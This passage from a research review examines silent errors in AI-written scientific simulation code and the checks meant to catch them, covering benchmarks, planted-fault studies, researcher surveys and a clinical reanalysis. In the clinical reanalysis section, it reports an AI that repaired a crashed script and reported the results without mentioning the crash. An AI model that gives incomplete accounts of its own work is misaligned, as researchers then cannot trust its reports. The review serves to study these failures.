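One diagnostic did reflect the error: the voltage drop across the liquid was at the bottom of the expected range. The agent attributed this to the liquid's high conductivity. But the high conductivity was itself a symptom of the error, because without the missing correction the ions moved more easily and so carried current more easily.

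The last chance to notice the error was the comparison with experimental data, but fitting the simulation to the data hid most of it. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a scientist wants to find D by measuring how fast a substance crosses a porous layer of thickness L. If the concentration differs by Δc between the two sides, the correct flux is

N = 0.3 D Δc/L.

A program without the correction uses N = D_fit Δc/L and adjusts D_fit to match the data. The best fit is D_fit = 0.3D, so if the true D is 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, the program returns 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s. With this value, it gives the correct flux for every Δc and L, so more measurements of this kind can't expose the error.

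Other measurements can. The table gives values in units of 10⁻⁹ m²/s. For the layers, this is the number that multiplies Δc/L.

| Quantity | Correct program | Program without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flux through the original layer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Diffusivity in free liquid | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Flux through a layer with ε = 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The electrode simulation kept the diffusivities fixed and fitted the reaction speed instead. Without the correction, too much carbon dioxide reached the catalyst, so the fit lowered the reaction speed until the current matched the measurements. The fitted exchange current density, which sets the reaction's basic speed, was 41% lower than in every other build. If the current is proportional to both this speed and the carbon dioxide concentration, the reduction would offset a concentration about 1.7 times the correct value.

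The simulation still reproduced the experimental curves, much as the tuned factor let the galaxy code pass its tests. A scientist who used the fitted value to compare silver with another catalyst would underestimate silver.

Castro and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own guide by comparing its results with those of a separate COMSOL model. Repeating the build would have been a much weaker check. Builds from the finished guide agreed with one another to within 0.04%, but builds from the uncorrected guide might have agreed just as closely on the wrong answer.

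### Noticing an error and acting on it

To deal with a silent error, an agent has to notice that something is odd, find the cause and judge whether it changes the conclusion. An agent can be good at one of these steps and poor at another. In two builds of the electrode simulation, users spotted stray points on a plot, and the agents then traced them to a loose convergence test. An agent also quickly found the two conflicting diffusion formulas once a user asked it to compare two builds that disagreed. When the conservation term was missing, the agent had an obvious symptom but couldn't find the cause.

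Agents may also notice a problem and use the wrong result anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems and a tool for running code to 14 models, many of them small. After each successful run, the researchers changed the printed numbers by a factor of up to two and sometimes reversed their signs. The models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of cases overall, and in 33.5% of cases on problems they could solve without the tool.

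The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where these models adopted the altered number, they had mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, respectively, and had written down the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Six of the models tested also received the same wrong numbers from the user, and adopted them 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when the numbers came from the tool. The models seem to have trusted the tool too much, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

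Checking helps only if the check gives good evidence. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the output of data analysis tools but left the source tables intact. This lowered the success rate on 118 tasks by 26–39 percentage points, depending on the agent software. Repeating the task worked well when only the first output was wrong, but when later outputs could be wrong too, agents sometimes checked their answer and still adopted the wrong one.

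### SIRIS: errors that matter and errors that don't

Every simulation leaves something out, so a scientist also has to know which errors affect a decision. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using a simulator of the computer systems that run LLMs. They planted one of seven errors in the simulator and gave the models its code, its output and a description of the real system. The models then had to choose the fastest of four designs for a given workload.

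The problems come in pairs that share the same designs, planted error and apparent winner, and differ only in workload. In the *upheld* problem, the apparent winner is the best design according to the unaltered simulator. In the *overturned* problem, another design is better. An agent that always trusts the altered simulator therefore solves only half of the problems, and one that always rejects it solves at most half.

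In one pair, a graphics processor (GPU) that has read a long document can either answer questions about it or send the stored data to a less busy GPU. All transfers from one GPU share a single network connection, but the altered simulator gives each pair of GPUs its own connection, which makes simultaneous transfers look too fast. The table shows the time in seconds within which 95% of requests finish. The other two designs were slower in both cases.

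| Problem | Stay on the same GPU | Move, altered simulator | Move, unaltered simulator | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 3.465 | 2.826 | 3.030 | Move |
| Overturned | 1.816 | 1.649 | 2.056 | Stay |

Transfers are about twice as large in the overturned problem, so sharing the connection costs enough time there to change the ranking.

Thirteen models attempted each of the 58 problems three times. They could read the files but not run any code. After choosing a design, each model had to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that it considered important.

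The models identified the planted error in 1,238 of 2,262 conversations (55%). In 319 of those, about a quarter, they still chose the wrong design. The table shows the kinds of mistake and how much slower the chosen design was than the best one, based on the eight models with such measurements.

| Mistake after identifying the error | Conversations | Median increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the wrong design | 190 | 24% |
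| Dropped the right design | 102 | 14% |
| Replaced the wrong design with another wrong one | 27 | 47% |

GPT-6 Astra identified the error in all 174 of its conversations and chose correctly in 166. Grok 4.5 identified it in 13 and almost always chose the option that appeared best in the altered simulator. With the unaltered simulator, both models chose correctly nearly every time, so a test using only that simulator would not have revealed the difference between them.

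Whether an agent chose correctly often depended on whether it estimated the size of the effect. On the upheld GPU problem, GPT-6.1 Sol calculated that sharing the connection would raise the time for moving the work to about 3.03 seconds, which was still faster than staying, so it kept the design. In one attempt at the same problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash also found the missing shared connection, but it assumed the delay would be severe and switched to the slower design. On the overturned problem, it estimated the new time at about 2.02 seconds and correctly switched.

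### Telling models to read the source code

Many models didn't look at the relevant code until the review. GPT-5.6 Sol read it before its first choice in only 7 of 174 conversations. Hwang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three models, telling them to read the simulator's source first and check it against the description of the system.

| Model | Instruction to read the source | Error identified, of 174 | Upheld problems correct, of 87 | Overturned problems correct, of 87 |
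|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 171 | 69 | 81 |
| | Yes | 171 | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 112 | 76 | 34 |
| | Yes | 166 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 82 | 86 | 16 |
| | Yes | 123 | 78 | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol identified the error much more often and solved 25 more overturned problems, but it dropped the right design more often, so its total rose only from 110 to 119 correct choices. GPT-5.6 Luna's total fell from 102 to 99. The instruction may have hinted that something was wrong with the simulator, which would explain some of the unnecessary switches.

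A more specific instruction looks promising. In a smaller test, Hwang and colleagues told models to compare how an error affected each design and to look for evidence that the error removed the leading design's advantage. The models then solved both problems in a pair in 74 of 120 attempts, up from 61 with the ordinary review.

These results come from one simulator, and even the unaltered version is only a model of real hardware. The researchers also chose errors and workloads so that the apparent winner was wrong exactly half the time, which is unlikely in ordinary research. An agent that could run code might do better, because it could correct the simulator and see whether the ranking changed, but it would still have to find the error first.

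### Reviewers that also reject correct work

A separate reviewer can catch many planted errors if its task is to look for them. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, planted 65 defects in code for analysing X-ray observations. Automatic checks missed 47 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, as code reviewer, stopped 46 of those. These 46 included all 15 defects that gave wrong results without failing a test, such as an angle with the wrong sign. But 11 of the 15 copied errors that the system's reviewer had objected to in earlier work, so they may have been easier than most for an AI reviewer to catch.

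GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected 40 of 69 changes that had no planted defect, usually citing inadequate tests. Many of those objections identified real weaknesses, but dealing with them still took time. The eight reviewing models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects, and the three that caught the most also rejected the most changes without a planted defect.

An LLM auditor can catch a wrong result even when it appears consistently in a report, its results file and its log. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested reports of computed results. A conventional program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An LLM auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. The agent in the electrode study may have missed the porous correction partly because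 it had to build what the guide described, whereas the auditor had to look for faults.

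## Automated numerical checks on simulation code

The size of a mistake can affect whether it stops a simulation. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that simulate the motion of atoms, and sorts the agents' errors into three classes. A *benign* error hardly affects the result. A *loud* error crashes the program or gives obviously unphysical output. A *silent* error gives plausible but wrong results.

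Their example is the time step, the interval at which the program recalculates the atoms' positions. Suppose the user requests 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A step of 1 femtosecond is benign because it only slows the simulation. A step of 3 femtoseconds corrupts the results without causing a crash, and a step of 10 stops the run.

The standard method for moving atoms in a simulation can follow a vibration of period T only if the time step is shorter than T/π. In an organic liquid, the bonds between carbon and hydrogen vibrate fastest, with a period of about 11 femtoseconds, so the limit is about 3.5 femtoseconds. With a step of 3 femtoseconds, the simulation keeps running, but these bonds vibrate about 20% too fast. With a step of 10 femtoseconds, the atoms overshoot further each time until the program fails.

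Most of the silent errors that Park and colleagues found were harder to see in the script. In one test, an agent had to measure how far lithium ions spread through a liquid. In 99 of 100 scripts, it chose an option that subtracts the lithium ions' average motion instead of the whole liquid's. When another LLM marked the relevant passages in the software's manual, 66% of the scripts were right.

The researchers also ran the full system 30 times. Four runs ended in silent errors and none in loud ones. In one silent error, the agent reported a diffusivity from a simulation that was shorter than the system's own rule required. In three other runs, the agent reported a similar value but warned the user, so the researchers classed those errors as benign.

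### Stability and conservation

A program can check a stability limit before the simulation starts. Take a pollutant that drifts down a channel in which water flows at u = 2 m/s. The simulation divides the channel into cells of length Δx = 10 m and updates the concentration c in each cell after every time step Δt:

new c_i = c_i − (uΔt/Δx)(c_i − c_{i−1}).

The formula uses only the nearest cell upstream, so it works only if the water crosses no more than one cell per step:

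Δt ≤ Δx/|u|.

Here the time step limit is 5 seconds. With a step of 10 seconds, the formula becomes new c_i = 2c_{i−1} − c_i. A concentration of 1 in a single cell becomes −1 in that cell and 2 in the next after one step, then 1, −4 and 4 across three cells after two. After 20 steps, the largest values exceed 600 million in magnitude.

A conservation check adds up the pollutant in all the cells and tests whether the total changes only by what flows in or out at the ends. The unstable simulation passes this check because its cell values still add up to 1 after each step (−1 + 2 = 1, then 1 − 4 + 4 = 1).

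Both checks also pass if the agent enters the wrong speed. With u = 1 m/s, the time limit rises to 10 seconds and the total stays constant, but the pollutant takes twice as long to arrive. If the pollutant breaks down in water, the total should fall, so a check for a constant total would reject the correct program and accept one that leaves out the decay.

*Reliability by Architecture* describes simulations that passed a conservation check despite running the wrong experiment. The task was to simulate injecting carbon dioxide underground at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days and then monitoring it until day 3,650. The LLM wrote input files that injected 5 or 10 kg/s and didn't stop on time. The simulations passed because the stored mass matched the injected mass, although injecting 10 kg/s for all 3,650 days would add 12.5 times the requested amount.

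### Exact solutions and refinement

Some equations have solutions that a program can be tested against. In the channel, a patch of pollutant should move a distance ut in time t and keep its shape. A program that mistakenly halves the speed fails this test, even though it passes the stability and conservation checks.

When no exact solution is available, a programmer can make one up. This is the method of *manufactured solutions*. The programmer picks a function, say c = sin(x − t), and puts it into the equation. With u = 2,

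∂c/∂t + 2 ∂c/∂x = −cos(x − t) + 2 cos(x − t) = cos(x − t).

If the program receives cos(x − t) as an extra source of pollutant, with matching initial and boundary values, it should return sin(x − t). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* used tests with such manufactured solutions to audit a collection of solvers, and an agent described in *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) writes them for its own code. As with the agents' own finite element tests, the program still passes if the agent derives the source from the same wrong equation it programmed.

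*AutoNumerics* (2026) describes a check for problems without an exact solution. The check substitutes the computed solution into the equation and measures the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. The check has the same weakness, because an accurate solution of the wrong equation has a small residual in that equation.

A *refinement study* needs no exact solution either. It repeats the calculation on finer grids and looks at how the answer changes. Suppose that a program calculates the heat flow through a wall, and that halving the grid spacing twice gives 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01. If the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the grid spacing, each halving divides the change by 2ᵖ. The observed order is therefore

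p = log₂[(1.16 − 1.04)/(1.04 − 1.01)] = log₂(0.12/0.03) = 2.

The same assumption gives an estimate for an infinitely fine grid:

1.01 − (1.04 − 1.01)/(2² − 1) = 1.01 − 0.01 = 1.00.

In real studies, the measured order may not match the expected order exactly. In a worked example from the NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, a method that should have order 2 has a measured order of 1.79. An order far below the expected one can be a sign of a coding error, but a low order is not a fault in itself. *PDE-SHARP* (2025) reports that most LLM-written solvers reach only first order, which is normal for simple methods.

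Suppose the agent entered twice the correct conductivity for the wall. The heat flow doubles on every grid, to 2.32, 2.08 and 2.02. The changes are 0.24 and 0.06, so the observed order is still 2, and the extrapolated value is 2.00. The program still passes the refinement study, but its answer is wrong by a factor of two.

### Five wrong programs that converged

Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, tested this with a model of a heart treatment that destroys tissue with electric pulses. The task was to calculate the impedance between an electrode and the surrounding ground (correct value 93.95 Ω). Claude Opus 5.5 had written a correct solver, and Dovelos made five copies, each with one faulty line. All five converged over three grids, so a refinement study would not have detected the faults.

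| Fault | Calculated impedance | Result of Dovelos's check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 Ω | Wrong boundary values |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 Ω | Wrong boundary values |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 Ω | Outside the proven range |
| Weight for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 Ω | Outside the proven range |
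| Factor of 2π missing in the current | 590.0 Ω | Outside the proven range |

Dovelos's own check caught all five without a reference solution. It first compares the voltages in the solver's output with the boundary values in a written specification. If they match, those voltages give a lower limit on the impedance, and a current that conserves charge gives an upper limit. A separate program calculates both limits from the specified conductivities, allowing for rounding errors, and the solver's impedance has to fall between them.

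The result of the check depends on which program supplies the current. For the results in the table, a separate program supplied it, using the correct conductivities. When a solver with swapped conductivities supplied its own current in Dovelos's earlier *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026), the limits were too far apart to support its answer but didn't prove it wrong.

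Dovelos also tested two solvers written by Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model. One never solved the equation and left the voltage at zero everywhere away from the boundary. Its answer was too small by a factor of about 1.5 million, yet it converged smoothly. The other produced no valid numbers but returned exit code 0, so a rule that accepts any run with exit code 0 would have accepted it.

Three LLM-written programs and five faults are too few to estimate how often this happens. The limits also apply to a steady, linear problem and would need more work for others. But the five faults do show that convergence is not evidence that a program solves the right equation. Checking that the answers were roughly plausible wouldn't have helped much either, since four of the five had about the right order of magnitude.

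### The Judge Agent

Automating many checks at once can catch a large share of silent failures. In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) describes a system with three agents. A Plan Agent turns the user's request into a specification, which lists the domain, equations, boundary conditions, initial conditions, quantities to report and tolerance. The Judge Agent then checks five things before any code runs:

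- whether the units in the equations agree
- whether the boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible
- whether the problem has a single, stable solution and the numerical method converges to it, which includes limits on the time step
- whether the Plan Agent has classified the problem correctly
- whether the computer can afford the resolution needed

If a check fails, the system redesigns the calculation, up to three times, or rejects the problem. If the checks pass, an Execute Agent writes and runs the solver. The Judge then checks the output for conservation, symmetry, physical limits such as non-negative concentrations, and the size of the residual.

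Yang used 134 cases, which he describes as covering 12 scientific domains. Twelve were problems he had used to design the checks. Another 72 came from 12 outside scientists, who each submitted six problems they had already solved. The last 50 were inputs designed to make the system fail.

A case counted as a silent failure if the result looked correct but differed from the expert's by more than the accepted tolerance for that field, and the user got no warning.

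| Checks used | Silent failures, of 134 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 42% |
| Before the run | 8 | 6% |
| Before and after the run | 2 | 1.5% |

On the 72 tasks from outside scientists, the number of successes rose from 38 to 64. Of the other eight tasks, the Judge correctly rejected three that had no well-defined solution and rejected two because the request was ambiguous. Two more ran out of memory, and one gave a wrong answer.

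Both remaining silent failures involved equations with more than one solution. One was a simulation of a column under a heavy load. A perfectly straight column satisfies the equations, but a real one buckles to one side. The straight solution is symmetric and balances all the forces, so it passes the audit.

The fall from 42% to 1.5% is large, but the final figure may be 2.2%, because Yang's list of the 50 difficult inputs shows three that the audit missed, not two. The model behind the system is given as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main text but as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the supplement. Some of the improvement in the success rate may also come from extra attempts, because only the Judge prompts a redesign.

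Yang founded the company that develops the system. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, an independent coordinator collected the 72 tasks before the system ran any of them. The 50 difficult inputs had no such safeguard, and a rate that includes them doesn't describe ordinary research.

### Numerical faults and misread requests

The 134 cases include misread requests but don't show how well the Judge detects them. Twenty of the 50 difficult inputs were ambiguous or incomplete. One was a request to solve the wave equation, with no domain or boundary conditions. Another was "*k* = 0.1, solve diffusion", where *k* could be a conductivity or a rate.

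The Plan Agent wrote the wrong equations for four of the 20. The Judge flagged all four because the units disagreed or a parameter was unphysical. The system corrected three, and one needed a person to clarify the request. (Elsewhere, Yang gives the Judge's catch rate for such errors as 75%.)

These were misreadings that left a trace in the specification. Many don't. Suppose that a request gives a pipe's diameter as 2 cm and the specification records 2 cm as its radius. For slow, smooth flow, the flow rate is

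Q = πr⁴Δp/(8μL),

where r is the radius, Δp the pressure difference, μ the viscosity and L the length. Doubling r makes Q 16 times too large. But the units agree, the solution is stable and unique, and the program conserves mass, so the Judge has no reason to object.

The outside scientists' tasks may have included misreadings like this. The scientists compared the results with their own, so a misreading that changed the answer enough would have counted as a failure. But Yang doesn't report how many of the 56 original silent failures began that way, so the fall in the total could come mostly from fewer numerical faults.

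In an experiment that removed one check at a time, successes on the 72 tasks fell from 64 to 50 without the check for a stable solution and a convergent method. They fell to 60 without the unit check and to 62 without the check on the type of problem. Removing the cost estimate or the audit left the count at 64. Of the checks whose removal lowered the count, the unit and problem-type checks, which mainly test the specification, therefore made the least difference to correctness.

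Yang acknowledges that the system's error bounds hold only if the specification is right. In a separate test, an astrophysicist asked about gas falling onto a compact object. The answer was within 0.3% of a known formula, and the astrophysicist accepted it. But the answer left out the effects of relativity because the request hadn't mentioned them.

### Leaving less for the LLM to decide

The carbon dioxide system in *Reliability by Architecture* goes further by leaving much of the set-up to conventional code. An LLM reads the request, extracts the parameters and writes only the parts of the input file that the developers have no rule for. Conventional code converts units, calculates the initial state, sets the well pressures and builds the injection schedule. Besides checking the physics, it compares the input and the results with the request.

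To measure how much each part contributed, the developers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write input files for two problems, one with a plume of carbon dioxide and one with two wells. It made ten attempts at each problem in each of four set-ups, 80 in total. The developers accepted a simulation only if it finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

| Set-up | Files with valid structure, of 20 | Accepted simulations, of 20 |
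|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 5 | 0 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 | 0 |
| Also with automatic corrections to the file's structure | 20 | 0 |
| Also with calculated initial state and well controls | 20 | 20 |

Documentation solved the problem of invalid files, but none of the valid files described the right experiment. In the third set-up, all ten plume files had the wrong initial pressure and temperature, and all ten well files had unsuitable well pressures. A program can calculate these values from the depth and the density of the fluid, so there is little reason to let an LLM estimate them.

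The result is similar to that for the hydrology tools, where checked code also replaced choices by the LLM. But the developers had used both problems while writing their rules, so the score of 20 out of 20 does not show how well the system would do on a new kind of problem. An LLM also still extracts the requested values, and if it misreads one, the error could reach both the input file and the check.

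In another test, the developers planted seven faults in a valid file and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Four faults stopped the simulator at the start, the physics checks caught a fifth, and the other two went undetected. One of those two was a negative density for the solid rock, which the physics checks missed because they read only the fluid's density.

The other fault gave the caprock, the layer that should seal in the gas, the same permeability as the storage rock. That value is reasonable for rock, and the output didn't change over the simulated period, so finding the fault requires comparing each layer's permeability with the request. The system's general permeability check is too loose for this because it passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one.

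The physics checks also missed a numerical error. Raising the first time step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and switching off a safeguard in the solver changed the results by up to 8.57%, but only a comparison with the original simulation revealed the difference. Similarly, a time step of 3 femtoseconds can go unnoticed in a simulation of atoms.

The developers tried using an LLM to find contradictions between the request and the input file that their coded checks didn't cover. It found all 12 planted contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 correct files and sent the other 11 to a person. They left it out of the system. A scientist might still accept 11 unnecessary questions before running a simulation that takes a lot of computing time.

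### Which errors each check can find

The channel lets us compare the checks on the same faults. In the table, the conservation check tests whether the total stays constant, the exact solution is a patch that moves at a chosen speed without decaying, and the last check compares the entered values and processes with the request.

| Fault | Stability limit | Conservation | Exact solution | Refinement | Comparison with request |
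|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 10 s | finds | misses | finds | finds | misses |
| Code removes pollutant by mistake | misses | finds | finds | misses | misses |
| Code halves the speed | misses | misses | finds | misses | misses |
| Speed entered as 1 m/s instead of 2 | misses | misses | misses | misses | finds |
| Requested decay left out | misses | misses | misses | misses | finds |

Comparing the output with the exact solution reveals the most coding errors, but it doesn't reveal the wrong speed because the test sets its own speed. It can reveal the missing decay only if someone includes decay in the test. The check in the last column requires a reliable account of the request. Detecting the third fault this way would also require reconstructing the equation from the code, as Song and colleagues did with MOOSE input files.

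If the scientist measured the water speed as 2 m/s but the true value is 3 m/s, a program that uses the measured value still passes all five checks. Finding the error requires measuring the speed in the channel again.

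## How researchers check code written by AI

In February 2026, the astrophysicist Paul Sutter showed collaborators a new version of his program for finding voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. He had relied heavily on an AI model to write the update. The new version ran ten times faster and could handle surveys a hundred times larger. About ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator said something seemed off. The program handled the edges of the surveys wrongly, and every result that depended on that step was wrong too. Tangermann (2026) reports the incident in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, and Sutter described it in the magazine *Nautilus* in August.

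Survey edges are difficult for a void finder because a region without galaxies in the data may be a real void or may lie outside the area the telescope observed. Suppose a program counts the galaxies inside spheres of a fixed size, and the average sphere contains 40. A sphere centred on a flat edge of the survey lies half outside it, so the program counts about 20 galaxies in it even where their density is normal. If the program divides by the whole sphere's volume, it gets about half the true density and may report a void.

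Sutter called his own mistake subtle, so it was probably harder to see than this one. Faster runs and larger surveys don't test whether the edges are right. It took another person who knew the subject to see the problem, and researchers rarely report asking for that kind of help.

### What researchers say they do

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a survey of researchers who write code, conducted in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task, how they had used an AI tool for it and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and 62% mainly used ChatGPT.

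The 506 accounts with enough detail to classify mention these checks. An account could mention more than one.

| Check | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Looked at output other than plots | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Relied on their own knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
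| Compared the result with a known one | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain its code | 14 | 2.8% |
| Ran automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 10 | 2.0% |
| Did the calculation by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Tried a second AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

Running the code was the only check in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging (35%). This was less common for data handling (26 of 121, or 21%) and for mathematical and scientific computing (7 of 59, or 12%). In a typical debugging account, the researcher pasted an error message into the chat and accepted the fix if the message went away. This has the same weakness as the automated repair loop, because a fix can remove the error without making the code correct. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes were small syntax corrections or had also changed the science.

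Some researchers were much more careful. One made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them. Another tried the code on a small dataset with a known regression result. But careful checking can lapse as a project grows. One respondent admitted to reading the code less and running it more as it got longer and more complicated.

ChatGPT also helped one respondent find an error in other people's code. While reviewing a paper, the respondent noticed a mistake in it, described it to ChatGPT and pasted in about 2,000 lines of the paper's code. ChatGPT found the faulty part at once. But the reviewer had already noticed that something was wrong, which is the step that silent failures make difficult.

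The figures in the table are probably too low. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have looked closely at the numbers, and O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a test suite. About 29% of respondents said they regularly used unit tests, so the 2.8% doesn't mean that the rest never test anything. Many of the tasks also didn't need a test. For example, a researcher who asks for different colours in a bar chart can see whether they changed.

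Mistakes in data handling are much harder to see. A basin average that leaves out the land fraction, as in the hydrology scripts, looks like any other average.

Most respondents weren't using agents that run code and write their own tests. A researcher who uses such an agent has to judge whether its tests are good enough, and the finite element study found many that weren't.

### Confidence and checking

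Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own evaluation of the result. Researchers who reported more kinds of checks were hardly more confident in their evaluation (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). None of the five most common checks made a significant difference to that confidence.

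Confidence in the evaluation correlated more strongly, though still modestly, with confidence in the tool (0.33) and confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). The first correlation corresponds to about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

One explanation is that trust in the tool partly replaces checking. Another is that short written answers are too rough a measure of what people did to show a real relationship. The survey can't distinguish between the two, but it does give a reason not to accept "I'm confident I checked it" in place of a description of the check.

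Respondents were more confident evaluating plots than other results, with an average of 4.32 compared with 4.07. The higher confidence makes sense for a plot's appearance but less so for the physics behind it, since in the seepage problem a conductivity a billion times too large left the pressure plot unchanged.

Researchers with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the AI tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. Both groups reported similar checks, but the experienced programmers were somewhat more confident in their evaluations. Their confidence may have been justified, because someone with more experience may notice an implausible number that another person looking at the same output would miss.

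### Mistakes in the chat logs

For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan in May 2024 and interviewed 14 of them. Ten of the 14 supplied chat logs, and an eleventh demonstrated his tool during the interview. The logs recorded what the researchers had asked and what code they had received, so they provide some evidence of whether the researchers' checks worked, which a survey alone can't show.

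Eleven of the 14 researchers said they ran the code and inspected its output, for example by looking through the values in a table or checking its size. Two described explicit testing. Four used the model's explanation as evidence that the code was right, and one of them accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". Most were confident that they could catch errors.

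In one case from the logs, a researcher missed two errors after asking ChatGPT to turn the methods section of a paper into a signal-processing program. The program had to smooth the signal over a window of a certain length, find bursts of activity and merge those that were close together. ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines of code that ran, but the smoothing window was twice as long as it should have been, and the lines below the comment "merge close bursts" did not merge any bursts. The researcher accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

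Mistakes like these can change a scientific result. Suppose a burst has a constant height of 1 and lasts 50 milliseconds. Averaging over 50 milliseconds gives a peak of 1, but averaging over 100 milliseconds gives a peak of only 0.5. If the program counts only peaks above 0.6, the longer window makes it miss the burst. Without the merging step, the program can also count one event as two. These errors can offset each other, so the total may look normal.

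In another log, a researcher had inherited two versions of an attention check for an online experiment and asked ChatGPT which to use. ChatGPT chose one for its style and error handling, but the two versions did different things. One told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention the volume and let them continue after two more attempts. The researcher seems to have treated them as two ways of writing the same thing, though the choice could affect which participants could hear the experiment properly.

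A third researcher lost a night of data before finding a mistake ChatGPT had made. While adding a feature to a camera-control script of about 250 lines, ChatGPT had also removed the lines that turned the camera on. The researcher noticed the next day because the recording was empty. If ChatGPT had changed the exposure or frame rate instead, the camera would still have recorded, and the researcher might have had no reason to look at the script.

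O'Brien hadn't set out to find missed errors, and her logs covered only a small part of the participants' work. Three cases among so few people suggest that missed errors weren't rare, but can't be used to estimate a rate. The models were also from early 2024, and current ones are much less likely to drop a line by accident.

### The same clinical analysis, repeated

A more recent study, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), had a published analysis to compare with. It used data on 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original researchers had published the data and their R script.

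Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in three modes, an ordinary chat and two that could run code on the researcher's computer. In each mode, it received three kinds of request:

- propose research questions from the data
- write a statistical plan for a given aim, then carry it out
- carry out a plan that the researchers had written

With three repeats of each, this made 27 runs. Eighteen of them involved an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

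All nine of Claude's plans chose suitable statistical methods, but the code often departed from the plan. The table shows three of the mistakes.

| Mistake in the code | Runs | Correct value | Claude's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out eyes exactly at a cut-off | All six chat and code-mode runs with Claude's own plan | 5,978 eyes | 5,794 eyes |
| Included the number of injections | Four runs with the researchers' plan | Hazard ratio 1.43 | 1.22–1.26 |
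| Split the eyes' histories into too many intervals | One run with the researchers' plan | Concordance 0.749 | 0.867 |

The first mistake was writing "less than", or an equivalent, where the analysis needed "less than or equal to". It removed 184 eyes, about 3% of the group. The main result, the median time for an eye to reach good vision, was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, so a reader who saw only that figure could not have told that eyes were missing.

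The second mistake, adding the number of injections to the formula, had a larger effect. A hazard ratio of 1.43 means that an eye that starts with five more letters on the eye chart is 43% more likely to reach good vision at any given time, if it hasn't already. The number of injections depends partly on how the eye responds to treatment, so including it can distort this estimate. In their plan, the researchers said to leave it out and explained why. Claude included it anyway, and in four runs the estimate fell from 43% to between 22% and 26%.

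In the third case, Claude used Python instead of R and split the eyes' histories into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the original analysis. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two eyes reaches the outcome first, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The mistake made the model look better at this than it was. The same run also reversed the direction of another result, which Claude called paradoxical in its summary and interpreted as if it were real.

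Some differences were harmless if the reader noticed them. Several runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 instead of 1.43 because they calculated it for a difference of one letter on the chart instead of five. The two agree, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, but a doctor who missed the change of scale would think the effect was much smaller.

A good plan didn't guarantee correct code. In one run, Claude wrote the most detailed plan in the study and excluded the number of injections, but then included it in the formula. In another, Claude planned to treat eyesight as a continuous measurement but entered it as a set of categories, and the script crashed. Claude repaired the script and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. The concordance after the repair was 0.700, still below the correct 0.749.

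Repeating the analysis wouldn't have exposed the missing eyes either, because independent runs made the same mistake. A more detailed request that included the researchers' plan helped, with seven of the eight completed runs selecting the right number of eyes.

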